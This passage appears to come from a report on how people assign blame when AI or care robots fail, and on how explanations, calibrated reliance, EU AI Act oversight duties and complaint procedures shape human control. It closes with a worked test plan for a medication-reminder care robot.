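Nguyen and colleagues gave each of 199 Americans two of four invented cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user of the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself.

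Of the 190 people whose answers passed the checks in both cases, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one. People did so more often in the two cases where the company had contributed to the harm. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it a smaller share, saying the company should have taught it better.

Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Suppose someone had first given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. There are two ways to decide whether the AI's 15% went to the wrong place:

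- If the company should inherit all of it, the new shares should be 10%, 55% and 35%. Measured against this standard, some blame moved to the victim or user in 71 of 97 records, or 73%.
- If the three remaining shares should keep their proportions, the new shares should be about 12%, 47% and 41%. By this measure, extra blame moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 records, or 27%.

The first figure depends on the moral view that a company should answer for everything its AI does, so a juror who simply scaled up the other shares would count as moving blame to the victim. The second figure is better evidence that people changed their minds about the victim or user. One participant with the starting shares above raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and cut the company's from 40% to 30%. However, nobody divided the fault a second time with the AI still included, so some of these changes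 may only show that people's answers vary when they are asked again.

In the last part of the experiment, participants learned rules for converting fault into compensation and saw the result of their answers on a live calculator. Two-thirds learned a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that denies a victim any compensation if she was at least 50% at fault. None of the four threshold rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Together, they raised the share of verdicts on the victim-favouring side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

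After people learned such a rule, only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned rules without thresholds. The people whose verdicts crossed did not mention the money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51% by assuming that it had promised to keep the manuscript safe, which the case did not say. Knowing the rules seems to change few verdicts, but people may not give their real reasons for a change.

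### When the AI is a teammate

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people can assign more responsibility to a human who works with an AI. In four experiments with a total of 1,801 participants, each participant read about a two-member team that handled loan applications at a bank and made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was human, and the other was either an AI system or another human. The story did not say which member had caused the mistake, and participants divided the responsibility using sliders from 0 to 100.

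| Participants | Whose responsibility | With an AI partner | With a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | The participant's own | 48 | 41 |
| 602 | An employee's, after serious harm | 65 | 51 |
| | An employee's, after minor harm | 65 | 54 |
| 296 | The participant's own | 59 | 48 |
| 601 | The participant's own | 56 | 45 |
| | That of an employee called Jo | 64 | 55 |

The pattern held in every comparison. Nyilasy and colleagues propose that people see an AI as less free to choose, because it works within limits that humans set, and so assume that the human was in charge. In the second experiment, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points of difference. However, participants rated autonomy only after they had assigned responsibility, and they may have adjusted one answer to fit the other, which weakens this evidence. In the other experiments, the researchers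 found no sign that a threat to people's self-worth, or beliefs about whether the AI had a mind, explained the effect.

In the first experiment, participants took 48% of the responsibility when their partner was an AI, but only 41% when their partner was human. Working with an AI may therefore have made it harder for people to shift responsibility to their partner, without making them accept more than half. But observers assigned about 65% of the responsibility to a human who worked with an AI, with no evidence that he had done more than the AI, and a moral crumple zone could begin this way.

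### Why the findings seem to conflict

Carro and Lagnado compared a human with an AI in the same story and found that people often blame the AI more. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a human who had an AI partner with a human who had a human partner, and found that an AI partner makes the human look more responsible. Both findings can be true because the comparisons differ. In Nyilasy and colleagues' first experiment, the AI partner increased the human's share of responsibility, but the AI still received slightly more than half.

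Another difference between the stories is that Henry Brown's AI clearly chose the crime by itself, whereas the bank story did not say who had made the mistake. Participants had to guess, and they seem to have assumed that a human controls an AI even when it is called a teammate. Perceived autonomy could plausibly explain both results. People may blame an AI that visibly makes its own choices, but blame the human when the AI seems to follow human instructions. However, none of these experiments presented the same AI as a tool to some people and as a teammate to others.

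The form of the question matters too. Henry Brown and the AI could both have scored 90, but in the other experiments any share the AI lost had to go to someone else. "Responsibility" is also a milder word than "blame", and an employee may accept responsibility for a team's mistake without thinking she did anything wrong.

Some people refuse to blame a machine. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, told participants about an assistant who advises a repairman whether to divert a runaway train. When the assistant was a robot, 39% of the 370 participants rejected it as a target of blame. Starr and colleagues excluded them, and the rest blamed robots more than human assistants. For advice not to divert the train, average blame was 5.3 for the robot and 3.4 for the human on a scale from 0 to 10. An experiment that included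 the excluded participants might have found less blame for the robot.

### How wording moves blame

People learn about most failures from someone's description, and the description can change whom they blame. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments on words that suggest a robot has a mind. When the stories contained these words, participants held the robot more responsible for bad results than for good ones. After the researchers removed the words and clarified the question about responsibility, participants gave the robot more praise for good results than blame for bad ones. Because the researchers also changed the question, the words alone may not explain the reversal.

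References to feelings may have a similar effect. According to *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, emotional information about a robot can make its actions seem more intentional, which could lead people to wrongly hold it morally responsible. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, participants played a game for real money. Those who afterwards rated their robot opponent as more able to feel also held it more responsible for their poor winnings. The researchers found no such link for a computer opponent. But participants who thought the robot was better able to plan and act saw it as less of a cause of their winnings, so people don't always blame a robot more when it seems more humanlike. For AI systems that people use every day, Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between seeing a mind in an AI and blaming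 it.

Mentioning what someone knew can also make them look guiltier. In three experiments in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation*, people judged a knowledgeable actor to be more of a cause than an ignorant one who had done the same thing, and they could imagine more ways the knowledgeable actor might have prevented the outcome. A report that the nurse "knew she sometimes refused her tablets" could therefore lead people to blame him more, even if he had no way of knowing about the latest refusals.

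Even a neutral technical description can shift blame. In their fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, this description lowered the man's blame rating from 50 to 28, although he had done nothing different. The language model was rated 70 and the tool 79. When the man had ordered the hacking, the description made no significant difference. A care company that describes its robot as a chain of technical components might make its own role look smaller in the same way.

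### Two predictions for the care robot

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignettes, short invented stories that people read online. The stories state who did what, but after a real accident the people involved often dispute this. The participants had not lost money or seen a parent taken to hospital, and nobody suffered because of their answers. Most came from English-speaking countries, and no experiment was about a care robot. The company can use the results to predict who will get the most blame, but it should not expect the same scores.

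Suppose first that the robot in the case of the hospitalized patient followed a fixed rule. People will probably put the most blame on the doctor who typed the wrong time limit and the technician who set the wrong harm level, then on the care company that failed to notice. They will probably blame the robot less, because it only did what its settings required. The doctor's blame rating may be far below Henry Brown's 87, because a typing error is not a crime.

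Now suppose the company had told a language model to look after the patient's medicine and let it decide when to call. The model judged that neither refusal needed an immediate call. More people will blame the robot, and many will also blame the developer if it skipped safety tests. Earlier research summarised by Starr and colleagues found that people blame a robot more than a human for failing to act in a dilemma, so they might blame the robot even more here. If the company then explains that a robot cannot be at fault, some people will shift part of the blame to the nurse or the patient. The nurse is especially likely to be blamed if the company has introduced the robot as his teammate and nobody knows exactly what went wrong.

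The company's first report could move blame unfairly in several ways:

| Wording | Who may get too much blame | What the wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "The patient refused her medicine and was later admitted to hospital." | The patient | The robot should have called for help |
| "The nurse and his robot partner missed two refusals." | The nurse | He received no alert |
| "The robot didn't want to disturb the nurse." | The robot | It has no such wish, and people chose its settings or let it decide |
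| "The alert component did not receive a signal from the planning component." | The components, instead of the people who set them up | Who chose, set and tested them |

For the robot with the fixed rule, a fairer report would be: "The robot did not call the nurse after either refusal. The doctor had entered forty hours instead of fourteen, and our technician had set the harm level too high. Either mistake was enough to stop the call. The nurse received no alert." For the language model, the report should state that the model judged the refusals could wait, identify who allowed it to make that judgement, and state whether anyone had tested it on repeated refusals.

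The company can test a draft before an accident happens by showing versions of an invented report to people who have no connection with the company, with each person randomly assigned one version. They should rate the blame of everyone involved on separate scales and then divide 100 points of blame among them, since the two methods can give different results. If many readers blame the nurse, the company should check whether he had a duty and an opportunity to prevent the harm. If he did not, the report should make the missing alert more prominent. If readers blame the company for a mistake it made, it should leave the wording alone.

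## Checking that people understand the decision and can challenge it

An incident report helps people after something has gone wrong. Before the robot enters anyone's home, the care company also has to check that people can use the robot's explanations to spot a mistake and get it corrected. Good interaction with a machine that makes ethical decisions depends on five conditions, each of which the company can test. The thresholds in the table are suggestions, and the company should set its own before it sees any results.

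| Condition | Measure | The design fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows it is a machine | Afterwards, she says whether she dealt with a person or a program | More than 1 in 20 people get it wrong |
| She understands the decision | She predicts what the system would do in five changed cases | People average fewer than four correct answers, or do no better than people who got no explanation |
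| She relies on it to the right degree | The share of correct advice she follows, and the share of wrong advice she overrules | She and the system together do worse than the better of the two alone |
| She can intervene in time | The time she needs to stop or correct the system, compared with the time before its decision takes effect | More than 1 in 20 people are too late |
| She can contest the result | The share of justified complaints that lead someone with authority to correct the decision | Fewer than 9 in 10 do, or the correction comes too late to help |

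The first condition seems easy to meet for the patient, who can see the robot, but the nurse only hears a voice on the telephone. If he thinks the voice belongs to a colleague who has examined the patient, he may not ask whether she seemed confused. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required developers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

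Asking people whether they understood is a poor test of the second condition. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that an explanation can give people an illusion of understanding, especially if it fits what they already believe. It is better to ask the patient questions such as "Would the robot have called at 8.10 if the nurse lived five minutes away?" People can guess some of the answers, so the company needs a comparison group that gets no explanation.

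### Measuring calibrated reliance in 100 cases

Calibrated reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Suppose a duty supervisor at the care company reviews 100 recorded cases in which patients refused their medicine. In each case the robot recommends calling the nurse or waiting, and a panel of doctors and nurses has already agreed on the right answer. These results are invented:

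| | Robot right | Robot wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor follows the advice | 72 | 15 | 87 |
| Supervisor overrules it | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The supervisor followed 72 of the robot's 80 correct recommendations (90%) and overruled 5 of its 20 wrong ones (25%). She was right in 72 + 5 = 77 cases, while the robot alone would have been right in 80. We could not have told that she did worse than the robot just from knowing that she agreed with it in 87% of cases.

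Let a be the share of cases in which the robot is right, f the share of correct advice she follows, and o the share of wrong advice she overrules. Then:

share of right decisions = a × f + (1 − a) × o

She improves on the robot only if she corrects more mistakes than she adds, that is, if (1 − a) × o is greater than a × (1 − f). In the example she added eight mistakes, so she would have had to correct at least nine of the robot's twenty. A more accurate robot is harder to improve on. If it were right in 95 of 100 cases and she still overruled a tenth of its correct advice, she would add nine or ten mistakes and have only five to correct.

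The table doesn't show whether the robot changed her mind. To find out, the company can ask for her own judgement before it shows her the advice. Suppose that she was right at first in 74 cases, and that she disagreed with the robot in 30:

- In 18 of these the robot was right, and she switched to its answer in 10. Her relative AI reliance is 10/18, or 56%.
- In the other 12 she was right, and she kept her answer in 5. Her relative self-reliance is 5/12, or 42%.

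The robot's advice corrected ten of her mistakes and caused seven new ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten measured both corrected and new mistakes, or something similar. Twenty of the 22 asked people for their own judgement before showing them the advice. Being asked first may make people think harder, so the results may overstate how well people do when a screen shows the advice immediately.

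Trust ratings cannot replace these counts. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone can trust a system highly because it agrees with them. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely to accept its correct advice but less likely to resist its wrong advice.

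*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that moral advice may have no single correct answer. The company can still count errors where the whole panel agrees or where the answer depends on a fact, such as whether the patient took last night's tablet. It should leave disputed cases out of the count and use them to check whether supervisors can give their own reasons.

### What explanations do to reliance

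In Mishra, Holstein and colleagues' *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), 240 people in Germany and Austria judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct advice they followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overruled did not change statistically significantly (40.0% to 37.7%). People made more correct decisions with explanations because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. Even in the best condition they were right only 66.9% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting the advice.

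Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details. When the two assessments agreed, people who could see them overruled 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% among those who couldn't. But agreement didn't make the advice more reliable, because the researchers had chosen cases in which the AI was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. A care robot could similarly mislead a supervisor by reporting that "the medication log and the risk score" both support a call, if it calculates the risk score from the log.

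Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations failed to expose errors because they described the AI's reasoning without adding evidence about the car. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) had argued that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either does alone. The care robot's patient could check the log for a missed dose, but would have no way to check a risk score of 0.83.

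Other experiments give a mixed picture:

- *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice than explanations based on features did. But people who saw examples also resisted wrong advice less.
- In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding analyses written by a language model did not significantly change accuracy or reliance when people predicted incomes and reoffending.
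- *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that people without medical training made more accurate decisions about radiology reports when they had explanations.
- *Knowing (not) to know* describes two experiments in which experts could delegate predictions to an AI. Explanations of how the AI made predictions improved the experts' knowledge of their own abilities.

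Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give reason to expect only modest benefits from explanations. Felix Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) found that people performed better with explained AI advice than with no support, but little better than with unexplained advice. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains.

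Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 on people working with AI. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They did worse in decision tasks but better in creating content. They also did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI. The overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

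Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the same research and attributed part of the loss to how researchers ran the experiments. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Where participants got explanations without this feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no real gain. No study had varied feedback directly, and those that gave it may have differed in other ways. Still, feedback is easy to give, and the care company can tell supervisors after every visit whether the patient needed the nurse.

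### Asking for a judgement first, or giving evidence

A *cognitive forcing* design tries to make people think before they accept advice. For example, the supervisor may have to record her own decision before she sees the robot's, or wait before the advice appears. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that improved reliance in their studies, while common types of explanation had no effect. Mishra and colleagues note that cognitive forcing takes more effort. A supervisor with a hundred cases a day may start to click anything to reach the advice, so the company should use this design for calls against a patient's wish and not for ordinary reminders.

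A system can also give evidence for and against each option and make no recommendation, as the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023. For the call at 8.10, the supervisor would see:

> The reasons for **calling the nurse now** are that there is no record of last night's tablet, the time limit ends at 10.00, and the nurse needs forty minutes to get there. The reasons for **waiting** are that she clearly refused and asked for privacy, the log may be wrong, and a call at 9.00 would still get the nurse there by 9.40.

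The supervisor has to weigh these points herself, and she can check most of them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and people who were already sceptical may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

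Arguing against people's decisions also has a drawback. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommended an answer with one that provided analysis and one that played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but made people reject more good advice. The analysing AI reduced both kinds of error, but only when it performed poorly. Hiding a robot's recommendation could therefore do harm if the robot is highly accurate.

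### Control over a conflict with a robot

The patient's position differs from the supervisor's because the robot acts on her in her own home. Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, studied a small conflict of this kind. Twenty people sat inside a line of red tape and worked on a dot-to-dot puzzle. The experimenters told them that the line marked their comfort zone and that no robot should cross it. Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, then had to come half a metre inside the line to "scan" their work.

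Each participant experienced four versions. In two, the robot Pepper asked, "Can I proceed and cross the comfort line?", and in the other two it crossed without asking. In one version of each pair, it also explained why it needed to come closer. Participants trusted the robot significantly more when it asked (p < 0.001). Explanations made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.491), although the trust score included questions about whether the robot's behaviour was understandable and whether the explanation was helpful.

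Explanations may still be useful, since the study had only twenty participants, too few to rule out a small benefit. When Pepper crossed without asking, it explained itself only afterwards, and one participant said an explanation at that point gave her no more comfort. Pepper had also broken a rule the experimenters had announced, so people may have reacted to that as much as to their lack of control. The study measured how people felt about the robot, not whether they relied on it correctly.

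The care robot can apply this lesson without giving the patient a veto. It has time to ask her at 8.10, because a call at 8.20 would still bring the nurse by 9.00. It could say, "I plan to call the nurse at 8.20, because I have no record of last night's tablet. Is that wrong, or is there something else I should know?" The patient could then mention the old packet before the robot told anyone about her refusal. She could also ask to speak to the supervisor, who can cancel the call.

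### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
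- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires deployers to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties, like the others for high-risk AI, start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's annex. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which may include care robots.

A person who approves everything does not meet this standard. If the supervisor had approved all 100 recommendations in the example, she would have accepted the wrong advice along with the correct advice, and the patients would have been just as safe without her. She also can't catch a call that the robot fails to make if her screen shows only the calls it proposes, so the company should send her a sample of the cases in which the robot decided to wait.

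A supervisor may approve 99% of recommendations because 99% are right, so approval rates can't show whether supervision works. To find out, the company has to plant errors. Airports do this by sometimes adding an image of a weapon to a bag's scan to test whether the operator notices. The care company could mix invented cases with known mistakes into the supervisor's list, as long as she knows it does this and no invented case can send a nurse out.

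### Contesting the decision

The patient also needs a way to challenge a decision after the robot has acted. When EU data protection law allows a fully automated decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the organisation must let her give her view, get a person to intervene and contest the result.

A formal right to appeal may achieve little if people don't see the notice in time. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software that wrongly labelled tens of thousands of people as fraudsters. The agency sent many of the notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking, so they missed the deadline to respond. The state later reviewed about 22,000 decisions that the software had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong.

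For the care robot, a usable procedure has these steps:

1. The robot tells the patient what it decided, which facts it used and how she can object, by voice and on paper.
2. She can object in her own words, by telephone or through someone she chooses, without having to name the rule she thinks is wrong.
3. A person who did not approve the original decision reviews it. The reviewer sees the log and the patient's evidence, and has the authority to correct her record and change the robot's settings.
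4. If the decision still affects her, the company suspends the effect where this is safe. For example, the robot can stop sharing her remarks with the nurse during the review.
5. The reviewer gives her the result and the reasons within two working days, and checks whether the same mistake affects other patients.

If the company upholds none of 200 complaints about its robot, the robot may be excellent or the review may be a formality. Planted complaints can show which is true here too.

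### Records that make later explanations possible

A reviewer can explain the call at 8.10 only if the robot recorded what happened. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should have an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record the time, the robot's sensor data and its relevant internal states, so that investigators could work out what the robot did and why. Winfield and Jirotka argued that people trust airlines partly because investigators find out why aircraft crash and publish what they learn.

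For each decision, the care robot's recorder should store:

- the time, the medication log and the settings as they were at that moment
- what the robot heard, and how its software interpreted it
- the options it considered, and the rule or score that decided between them
- the version of the software and, for a language model, the complete input and output
- every message it sent, and anything a person did to approve, stop or change the decision

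A recorder can't guarantee a faithful explanation, but it preserves what testers need for a swap test. It also raises more of a privacy problem than an aircraft recorder does, because it records someone's home. The company could delete raw sound and images after a day unless someone reports an incident, and keep the shorter decision record for longer.

IEEE 7001, a technical standard published in 2022, gives developers and buyers a way to specify how transparent a system should be. It has separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and experts in legal disputes, each running from 0 (no transparency) to 5. The scale for users is roughly:

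| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that describes how the system behaves in typical situations |
| 2 | Interactive training |
| 3 | A short explanation, on request, of what the system just did |
| 4 | An answer, on request, to what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanations adapted to the user and the situation |

Level 4 would suit the care robot well. The patient could ask, "What will you do if I refuse tonight?" and object to the answer before anything happens. But a higher level is not always better. One participant in Welzel and colleagues' study said she would want to be able to turn off repeated explanations in daily life. The levels describe what a system offers, not whether people understand it, so the company still has to test the robot with patients.

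### A test plan for the care robot

The company should run the test in a furnished flat with dummy tablets and a telephone line that reaches only the test team. The 60 patients should be over 70 and take medicine every day, and some should have poor hearing or eyesight. On the first visit, half of them, chosen at random, get the robot's explanation, and the others hear only that it is calling the nurse. On the second visit, everyone gets the explanation.

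| Participants | Task | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 60 patients, first visit | Refuse a tablet, then predict what the robot would do in five changed cases | The group with explanations averages at least four correct answers, and at least one more than the other group |
| The same patients, second visit | Find a packet showing that the log is wrong, and correct the robot or reach the supervisor within ten minutes | All 60 succeed |
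| 20 nurses | Take the robot's telephone call, then say who was calling and what the caller could not know | At least 19 know that it was a machine, and at least 18 name one thing it could not establish |
| 12 supervisors | Judge 100 recorded cases, including 10 in which the robot wrongly waits and 10 in which it wrongly calls | On average, they follow 90% of correct advice and overrule 9 of the 10 wrong decisions to wait and 5 of the 10 wrong calls |
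| The company's complaint reviewers | Decide 20 planted complaints, of which 10 are justified | They uphold at least 9 of the 10 and correct the record or setting within two working days |

The second pass mark is strict because even if all 60 patients succeed, the true failure rate could still be about 5%. When nobody fails, 3 divided by the number of people tested gives a rough upper limit on that rate. The supervisors' marks differ because a wrong decision to wait can put a patient in hospital, while a wrong decision to call usually intrudes on her privacy and takes up some of the nurse's time. A supervisor who just meets these marks gets 72 + 9 + 5 = 86 cases right, six more than the robot alone. The company should also measure supervisors without the robot, to check that its advice improves their decisions.

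A supervisor should see far fewer than twenty errors in 100 cases at work, so the test may keep her unusually alert. The company should repeat it during the first month of normal use, with planted errors in about one case in fifty. If any group misses its target, the company should change the design and test it with new participants, because the original ones already know what to look for.
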